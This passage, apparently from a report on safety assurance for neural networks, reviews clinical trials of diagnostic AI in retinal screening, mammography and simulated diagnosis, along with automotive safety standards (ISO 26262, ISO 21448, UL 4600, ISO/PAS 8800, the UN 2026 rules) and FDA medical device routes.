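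Midway through the trial, the researchers began seeking people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more cases. These patients accounted for 101 of the 198 cases. If their disease was more advanced than usual, the trial may slightly overstate IDx-DR's sensitivity, because the system was best at finding severe disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 cases that threatened sight.

IDx-DR could not read the images of 33 other people, ten of whom had the disease. If these ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%. A clinic can avoid these misses by referring everyone whose images are unreadable.

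The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity. But only 12 of the 819 people were Asian. At the trial's overall rate, about three of them would have had the disease, which is too few to show whether the system works equally well for Asian patients.

Based on these results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to work without a clinician interpreting the images, the first such authorisation for a diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. IDx-DR's maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have since installed it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

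The company also developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which photographs less of the retina, with less contrast. The 2017 trial could not show how well that version worked. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight clinics in 2023.

Researchers have tested another system, EyeArt, on a much larger scale. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that it found 95.7% of the cases that needed a referral in 30,405 consecutive English screening visits. Heydon and colleagues, who ran the screening study, also found that EyeArt cleared only about 54% of the people who did not need a referral. It could still save work as a first filter, but without a human reader to check its results, it would unnecessarily send nearly half of those people to a specialist.

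### Working conditions in Thailand

Beede and colleagues did fieldwork with nurses in the Thai provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken, and bright rooms shrink the pupils and make the pictures worse. The system also needed an internet connection to analyse each image. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

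Observation of this kind can explain why a system's sensitivity differs between clinics, although it doesn't measure that sensitivity. It also shows what the system replaces. Nurses had previously assessed each photograph before sending it to an eye doctor, and Beede and colleagues found that some nurses did this better than others.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later, larger prospective study at nine Thai sites. Among 7,651 patients, the network's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its results. Specificity was about 95% for both. So the system worked well in ordinary clinics, and it missed less disease than the specialists who served as its safety check.

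### Care with AI and care without it

An accuracy study compares a system's answers with the truth. A randomised trial compares patients whose care includes the system with patients whose care doesn't, so it can also measure what happens after the diagnosis.

The largest study in this field is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial from the first section. According to Lund University, the AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found at screening by 29%.

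The extra cancers found at screening explain most of the gain in sensitivity. The final figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If interval cancers hadn't fallen, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%, compared with the 80.5% observed.

Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms more than two years later, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

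ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. If the true rates are the ones observed, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. That is about 11 times the size of MASAI, and deaths from breast cancer are rarer still.

Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer tumours larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but they did not test whether chance could explain these differences. MASAI is nevertheless the strongest evidence available that a diagnostic network can improve a screening programme. It covers one programme in one country, and experienced radiologists still read every mammogram.

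Randomised trials of retinal screening have measured other benefits. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an IDx-DR eye examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. All 81 assigned to IDx-DR were examined, compared with 18 of the 83 who were referred.

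That difference matters more than a few points of accuracy. If 1,000 people have the disease, a system with 87% sensitivity that examines all of them finds 870, while a perfect doctor who sees only 22% of them finds 220. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* found that a clinic in Bangladesh could see about 40% more patients per hour with the same system. Neither trial measured whether patients kept their sight.

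### Simulated patients

Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's information at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, instead asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, as Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports.

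*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. One language model plays five doctors. The first ranks the likely diagnoses, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the others' work. A second model holds the case file and reveals a finding only if MAI-DxO requests it. If the file doesn't contain a test's result, this model invents one that fits the case. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

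In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The underlying language model, used alone, identified an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

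The advantage over physicians is far too large to be chance, since a score of 83% on 304 cases has a margin of error of about 4 points. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain it. The earlier version did as well on the 56 most recent cases as on older ones, and most of those 56 appeared after the model's training data ended.

The comparison with physicians depends on whether they can use reference materials. In the *Science* study, physicians scored 22% on the hard cases without them and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, though a general physician would refer many of these patients to specialists.

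The hard cases also include no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients with lasting fatigue have a serious rare disease. A system that finds 83% of these cases but wrongly suspects 5% of the other patients would raise 83 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Its score on the hard cases would be the same if it wrongly suspected half of the other patients.

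Simulated patients also answer every question clearly, truthfully and in medical language, whereas real patients forget, misunderstand and leave things out. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a different study, in which a language model diagnosed real emergency patients from their records. But the model received only text, while clinicians also have to interpret images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

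In a simulation, tests don't harm patients or take days to return results, and patients don't get worse while waiting, so the study can't show whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. According to EconoTimes, the company has not given a start date.

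### Does a clinician catch the errors?

Many diagnostic systems leave the final decision to a clinician. How much this helps depends on whether the clinician judges each case independently. Suppose a network misses 13% of cases and a clinician working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can flag a case, together they miss 2.6%. If the clinician always accepts the network's answer, they still miss 13%, the same as the network alone.

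Experiments show that clinicians often accept wrong answers from AI systems, a tendency called *automation bias*. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 80% to 20%.

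Training physicians to use AI critically does not remove the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

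The physicians who received the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3%, against 84.9% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, it was about 23 points on those cases. The experiment was small, and few real systems are wrong half the time. But rare errors may be even harder to catch, because a clinician who has seen the system get 50 cases right has little reason to question the next one.

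Clinicians may also lose skills that they stop practising. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of polyp, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI fails may have a weaker backup than before it bought the system.

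In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists who knew the software's risk scores found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI, with no loss of specificity. This shows that a clinician and a network can do better together than clinicians do alone. But it doesn't show that the radiologists found cancers that the network missed, because the whole gain could have come from cancers that the software flagged.

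### After release

Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), counted recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled products had no reported clinical validation. The total is not a count of injured patients, because a recall can be as minor as a software correction, and it leaves out problems that nobody noticed.

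A device can become less accurate without any change to its own software. De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial breast screening network on stored mammograms from 55,916 women in a British regional programme. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, the network would have called back 48% of the women for more tests, compared with the 5% the programme called back. Adjusting the threshold lowered the network's rate to 13%. The researchers also found that the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, which changed the images but not the network.

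A hospital would notice that change quickly, because the number of women called back would jump within days. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. If sensitivity falls from 87% to 77%, a screening programme needs about 82 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At a prevalence of 0.6%, that means screening almost 14,000 women and then waiting up to two years for the missed cancers to appear. Radiologists could find some misses sooner by rereading a random sample of the mammograms that the network cleared. At 87% sensitivity, though, they would find a missed cancer in only about one of every 1,200 they reread, even if they overlooked none.

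## How do vehicle safety standards admit learned components?

Car makers had a detailed method for assuring software long before they put neural networks into cars. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers injuries caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. It was designed for software that people write line by line. Later standards and regulations have had to address learned components, which are not written that way.

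### From a hazard to a line of code

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with hazards, such as a lane-keeping assistant turning the steering wheel hard at motorway speed. They rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and how hard it is for a driver to control (1 to 3). A table converts the ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, where D brings the strictest checks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, which amounts to adding up the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only the manufacturer's normal quality management, or QM.

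Violent steering could kill, could happen on any drive and is beyond most drivers' control, so it scores 10. A common remedy, which Werling and colleagues describe, is to limit the steering force. In code, this can be a single rule that applies the limit whenever the requested force exceeds it.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace the safety requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. A second engineer inspects the code, and testers then measure how much of it the tests run. Here, one test with a force above the limit and one with a force below it are enough to run every line and branch. At level D, the standard highly recommends a stricter measure, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

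ISO 26262 also recommends formal verification for checking code at levels C and D, though less strongly than it recommends inspection. A proof would be easy for the steering limit, and it would cover every force that the rest of the software could request.

### Where a network breaks the chain

A network may have to detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within a metre. Its code is a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a non-linear function. An inspector can confirm that the loop is correct, but this doesn't show that the network meets the requirement, because a network that recognises cats would use the same loop.

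Code coverage is no more informative than code inspection, because a single image runs almost every line. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the network would detect nothing, but the inspection and coverage results would not change.

Engineers can trace the pedestrian requirement to the network as a whole, but not to particular weights. When they change the steering limit in ordinary code, they know which line to edit and which tests to repeat. Retraining a network to perform better at night can change every weight and may make the network worse at dusk, so they have to repeat all the tests.

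ISO 26262 also requires engineers to correct every software error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this the standard's biggest limitation for automated driving. No current perception system meets the 50 m requirement every time, so thorough testing will always find violations, which engineers can make rarer but can't eliminate.

The standard allows more leeway for hardware, because parts wear out at random. At level D, its target is fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. Participants in a series of Swedish industry workshops asked whether a missed pedestrian could count as a hardware failure. This would usefully replace "no errors" with a rate, but a worn part fails in one car at a time, while a network that misses a pedestrian in some unusual light will do so in every car that runs it. The target would also be hard to test. By the 3/n rule, showing that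 a network meets it would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night.

In 2017 Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo examined how replacing written code with a learned component would affect the ISO 26262 life cycle. They found problems in five areas, including identifying hazards, the types of fault to look for and the use of training data, which can only partly specify what a component should do. They also found that many of the standard's software techniques assume a program written as a series of instructions. They recommended that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of its details, so that engineers could look for an equivalent that works on networks. They advised against encouraging end-to-end networks, because the standard relies on dividing a system into parts with their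 own requirements.

For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops in Sweden with industry partners including Volvo, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems. Twenty-nine respondents said that their organisations found it particularly difficult to check features based on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The papers proposed formal methods more often than any other solution, but the respondents were keenest on simulated tests, which 18 rated extremely promising. None of the solutions in the papers addressed how to specify requirements for a network.

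The survey covers only the summer of 2017. Borg and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and LinkedIn, only 20 of them worked mainly on cars, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. They argued that the gap between neural networks and ISO 26262 was too wide for small updates and needed new standards, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Most of the later changes have come in separate documents, as they proposed.

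### Putting the network in a cage

Engineers can use a network without changing ISO 26262 by adding a *safety cage*, the approach the workshop participants favoured. A safety cage is a type of *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks a network's inputs or outputs during use and can trigger a safe response. Engineers develop the simple cage to a high integrity level and the complicated network only to QM. The steering limit is an example, since it applies regardless of the force the network outputs.

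This works best while a person is supervising. SAE International, a standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2, the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions and the driver takes over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain.

Suppose a gentle drift out of the lane scores 3 for severity, 2 for exposure and, with an attentive driver, 1 for controllability. The total of 6 means QM. If nobody is watching the road, the controllability score rises to 3 and the total to 8, which means level B. A limit on steering force doesn't help, because the drift stays within the limit. A monitor that could stop the drift would have to detect the lane, so it would need a camera and probably a network of its own. Werling and colleagues conclude that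 from Level 3 upwards, everything involved in detecting and reacting to danger must meet demanding safety requirements.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 has another gap that would exist even if networks never made mistakes. It covers only departures from a car's intended behaviour and does not assess the intended behaviour itself. Werling and colleagues point out that if the design doesn't cover potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned under the standard.

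ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera can't make out an obstacle in low sun. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as the low sun, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system to deal with known hazards and use tests to search for unknown ones. The search continues after release, with data from cars in use.

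The evidence comes mostly from testing. A manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance no more than with a competent human driver. Engineers then break this limit down into targets for different types of scenario and test against them in simulation, on a track or on the road. For a Level 2 lane-keeping system, Werling and colleagues suggest one failure per 1,000 hours as an example of a tolerable rate, because the driver can usually correct it. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a failure would support that rate.

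A learned component can be dangerous even if it has a low integrity level under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a perception network judges suitable. They rate this network only QM (quality management) because the driver remains responsible. But if the network wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering, even though nothing is broken. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to assess that remaining risk, and Abbaspour and colleagues propose reducing it by confirming the car's location with different kinds of sensor. Their example is a paper exercise, so it doesn't show how often such a network would be wrong, but it shows that a team could follow ISO 26262 correctly and never examine the network.

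UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, requires a *safety case* for driverless cars. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case must cover topics listed in the standard, including machine learning, maintenance and foreseeable misuse, and an independent assessor checks it. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests, so a manufacturer can offer a proof, a simulation or road data, as long as it explains why the evidence supports the claim.

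The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. For the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus, an indicator could be the share of stops that end too early. Such an indicator would have begun to rise after Waymo's August 2025 software release, even though the crash rate did not.

### Requirements for data

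ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first ISO document specifically about the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and describes a life cycle for learned components, which Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) summarise in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. For a pedestrian detector, the life cycle would run roughly as follows.

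1. Engineers define what the network does and which hazards its mistakes could cause, such as driving on towards someone in a wheelchair.
2. They write safety requirements for the network, such as a minimum detection rate for wheelchair users by day and at night.
3. They turn these into requirements for the data. Both the training set and the test set need enough correctly labelled images of wheelchair users in both conditions.
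4. They train the network and check it against the requirements on the test set.
5. They monitor it in use, and collect new data and retrain it if it falls short.

This restores some of the traceability lost with neural networks. An engineer still can't identify the weights that detect wheelchairs, but can point to the images and the test results. This process would also expose a gap that neuron coverage can't, because a test set without wheelchairs would fail step 3. But adequate training data doesn't guarantee that the network has learned from it, so the result in step 4 is still an estimate from a sample.

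Formal methods also play a small role here. The most detailed guidance is in a general AI standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), which describes how to use them to assess the robustness of neural networks. A car maker could use a robustness proof to support a requirement about camera noise, but not one about the detection rate for wheelchair users, which depends on what real people and streets look like.

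Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into a numerical target for the network. They say the existing standards don't explain how to do this for Level 3 systems.

It is hard to convert a safety target for a car into an allowed error rate per image, because that rate depends on how the network's errors cluster. Suppose a regulator accepts one serious collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours, and a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours. The car may then miss one pedestrian in a million. Suppose also that the network receives 20 images of each pedestrian before it is too late to brake, and that detecting the person in one of them is enough. If its errors are independent, the network may miss the pedestrian in half of all images, because 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million. If errors always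 affect all 20 images together, as when the same glare spoils them all, it may miss only one image in a million. Partly correlated errors would put the limit between these two rates.

Some developers may be able to derive such targets. Werling and colleagues present BMW's method, which estimates the risk of the whole car from its components, as the missing step. But BMW used it for a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams, where far fewer things can happen than on a city street. Targets are harder to set for an end-to-end network, because it may have no separate pedestrian detector to give a target to. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving software, accept that manufacturers can't rely on standards alone for such systems.

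Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC committees are working on general rules for AI in safety functions. Their January 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses the problem but contains no requirements. The committees plan to set requirements in a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It was still a draft in 2025, when BMW's engineers were already building on ISO/PAS 8800.

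### The UN rules of June 2026

Most of these standards are voluntary, but complying with a regulation can be a condition of selling a car. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. There are two similar sets of rules because countries cooperate under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

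Both sets of rules cover the company as well as the car. According to UN News (2026), a manufacturer needs an audited *safety management system* that covers the product's whole life. Auditors check, for example, who makes safety decisions, whether those people are qualified and how they learn of problems. An audit can reveal that nobody repeats the pedestrian detection tests after an update, but it can't establish that the network detects pedestrians.

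The manufacturer then tests the car in simulation, on a track and on the road, and must show that its test environments, including the simulator, are credible. It submits a safety case, which a government approval authority reviews under Regulation No. 185. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a designated assessor may review it instead (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report how it performs, and the car must record safety data.

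The rules contain few numerical pass marks. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March 2026, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The main requirement is that the system drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

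Proposed wording for the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the comparison with a human driver. One approach starts from a reference driver and another from the behaviour expected in a given situation, and the wording gives neither preference. The choice could decide whether a system passes. A fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do might pass a comparison of crash rates but fail a comparison of behaviour if its cars drive past stopped school buses, which a careful driver would not do.

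Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) formally sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, but it won't apply in countries that have objected or postponed applying it. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* says the rules take effect about a month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation No. 185.

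The Global Technical Regulation does not directly bind manufacturers. After the vote, each member has to start its own process for writing some or all of it into national law, and can decline if it gives its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA began work on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

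Work on the UN rules continues. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from an October 2026 meeting that show where governments see gaps. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end networks because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. It proposed identifying the problems before amending the rules. Britain proposed common definitions for remote support, and possibly new requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't arrive. Such a requirement would not have prevented the violation in Austin, where the car received the wrong help, but the British paper also suggests further study of remote assistance.

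The European Commission presented a study of indicators that might warn of crashes before they happen. On records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. These indicators could help authorities monitor a fleet without waiting for injuries. But the records come from human drivers, and neither indicator would detect a car that leaves a school bus stop too early on an empty road.

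### Fixed tests or a safety case

An older UN regulation shows what a more prescriptive rule looks like. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If another car cuts in, having visibly moved sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the system has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. At 10 m/s this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s².

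The best argument for rules like this is that outsiders can check them. Any test track can stage the cut-in, every manufacturer faces the same requirement, and a car that hits the other vehicle fails regardless of its documentation. The rule is also a specification in the sense used earlier in this report, so engineers could try to prove that a planner meets it, assuming that the car measures the gap and the closing speed correctly. A requirement to drive like a competent and careful human would need a precise definition before anyone could prove that a car meets it.

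A safety case, by contrast, comes from the company that wants to sell the car. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. Chen and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge similar problems, including confirmation bias and teams that write the argument to document decisions they have already made. They favour a newer method that requires authors to search for objections to their own claims and answer them.

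The best argument for safety cases is that no regulator can write the full list of tests. A fixed test covers only a situation that somebody thought of, and Waymo's recalls concerned flooded roads, freeway construction zones and long waits behind school buses. If passing the official tests were enough, a manufacturer would have little reason to look for the next such problem. A safety case requires the manufacturer, which knows its own system far better than any regulator does, to explain how it searched for hazards and why it believes it found the important ones.

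Fixed tests also lose value once they are public. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. A driving network could similarly perform better in tests than on the road, without any intent to cheat, if engineers keep retraining it until it passes the known scenarios. A regulator can reduce this problem by varying the speeds and gaps or keeping some scenarios secret, but then manufacturers no longer know exactly what they have to achieve.

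In practice, regulators are combining the two approaches. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, contain performance requirements and tests, and supplement them with the manufacturer's documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. China's representative welcomed the UN rules but said the Chinese version would be more detailed. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the additions cover Levels 3 and 4. By contrast, a UN working group adopted changes to the safety management provisions of Regulation No. 157 in September 2026.

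Combining fixed tests with a safety case makes sense for learned components. Fixed tests suit requirements that a formula can express, such as the cut-in rule, and can exclude a system that is plainly not ready. They have to be repeated after each relevant update, because an earlier network's pass is little evidence that the updated one is safe. The safety case has to cover everything else, and its value depends on whether the authority has the staff and expertise to find weak arguments in it.

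Some critics want a firmer number instead. The European Transport Safety Council has called for the EU to base its acceptance criteria on recent accident data for the area and service in question, and to set them above the level of safety that traffic there already achieves. The EU's 2022 rules mention one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. Supporting that figure by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. An authority that adopted this criterion would therefore still have to rely on a safety argument to approve new cars.

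## How do medical device rules admit learned components?

Inspecting a neural network's code reveals little about its accuracy, whether the network drives a car or diagnoses disease. This caused less trouble in medicine than in driving because medical regulators never relied on code alone. They have long expected the makers of blood tests to show how often their tests detect disease in real patients, and they expect much the same of the makers of diagnostic networks.

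### Process, risk and evidence

The international standard IEC 62304 covers how a company develops and maintains the software in a medical device, and ISO 14971 covers how it manages risk. The company also has to show, with clinical evidence, that the finished device works.

Under IEC 62304, a company rates its software by the worst harm a failure could cause. Class A means no injury, class B an injury that isn't serious, and class C a serious injury or death. A retinal classifier whose mistakes could lead to patients losing their sight belongs in class C, unless something outside the software, such as a check by an eye doctor, lowers the risk. For class C, engineers write down the requirements, design and check every software unit, test the whole system, and track versions and known faults.

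A company can do all this for a network. The requirement might be a sensitivity of 85%, the software unit might be a short loop with a file of weights, and the test might be a set of labelled images. But the standard doesn't specify what sensitivity is good enough, how many images the test needs or which patients the images should come from. It also doesn't cover validation or final release of a device, even one that consists entirely of software (IEC, 2006).

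IEC 62304 also lets a company release software with known faults, as long as the company records them and shows that none creates an unacceptable risk. This rule suits neural networks, which will always make some mistakes.

Companies use ISO 14971 to decide which risks are acceptable. Suppose a network with 87% sensitivity screens 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 1,000 have eye disease. It misses 130 of those 1,000. If 2% of the 130 lose some sight before their next screening, about three people are harmed per 10,000 screened. The company compares this estimate with a limit it set in advance. ISO 14971 requires a limit but leaves the number to the company. If the risk is too high, the company could recommend more frequent screening and repeat the estimate. It also has to update the estimate with information from clinics after release.

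A missed diagnosis is therefore treated as a risk that occurs at some rate, and a network can pass even if it makes mistakes. The weak point of this approach is the evidence for that rate. If the 87% comes from clear images and many clinics take poor ones, the company will underestimate the harm. A company could also complete every document under both standards for a network that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Only clinical evidence can expose that mistake, and only if the researchers analyse patients with and without drains separately.

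The second edition of IEC 62304 had not appeared by early December 2026, so the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment remains current. Accounts of the new edition's progress conflict. Critical Software, an engineering company, reports that the final-draft stage began in May 2026 and that publication should follow in 2027. But IEC's *Health software*, a catalogue entry for the new edition, lists it at the much earlier committee-draft stage, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs describes a working draft from July 2026. Any forecast calls for caution, because a previous draft went to a vote in early 2021, as IEC's *Health software* (2021) records, and never became a standard.

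The new edition may not change much for neural networks. The July draft merges classes B and C and extends the standard to all health software, but IntuitionLabs reports that the draft's AI guidance is in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device already exists.

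| Route | Typical device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | General rules, plus any written for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | There is reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials |

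IDx-DR, the retinal system from the 2017 trial, was the first of its type and entered the market through the FDA's De Novo process. When the FDA grants a De Novo request for a moderate-risk device, it sets *special controls*, which are requirements for every later device of that type. EyeArt, a competing system, followed in 2020 through a 510(k).

A more recent example is software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The FDA first classified it in December 2023 and published the final order on 30 November 2026. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists algorithm failure and false positives among the risks that the special controls address.

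The 510(k) route saves time because a company doesn't have to repeat proof that already exists for earlier devices of the same type. A company can also use it for a network whose closest equivalent contains no AI. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the network and the earlier device can be substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and, among other conditions, the network doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

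Small losses in sensitivity can add up over successive devices. If each new device is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one it resembles, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original. Special controls would prevent this if they set a minimum sensitivity, but not if they only required the company to report the device's sensitivity.

### How strong the evidence has been

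In 2021 Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University examined the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which test a device on data already collected. None of the 54 devices the researchers rated as high-risk had a prospective study.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices. The device summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, the summaries identified a prospective study for 41 (8%) and a randomised study for 12 (2%).

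Both counts depend on what companies put in the public summaries, so they miss any studies left out. A retrospective study may be enough for some products, such as software that outlines an organ for a doctor to correct, but it is weaker support for a system that gives a diagnosis by itself. IDx-DR did worse in its prospective trial than an almost identical version had done on stored images, and most authorised devices have never had a comparable test.

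### Approving a change in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can alter any of a network's answers, so a company that retrained every month might have to apply every month. In 2022 the US Congress gave companies another option, the *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application, and the company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

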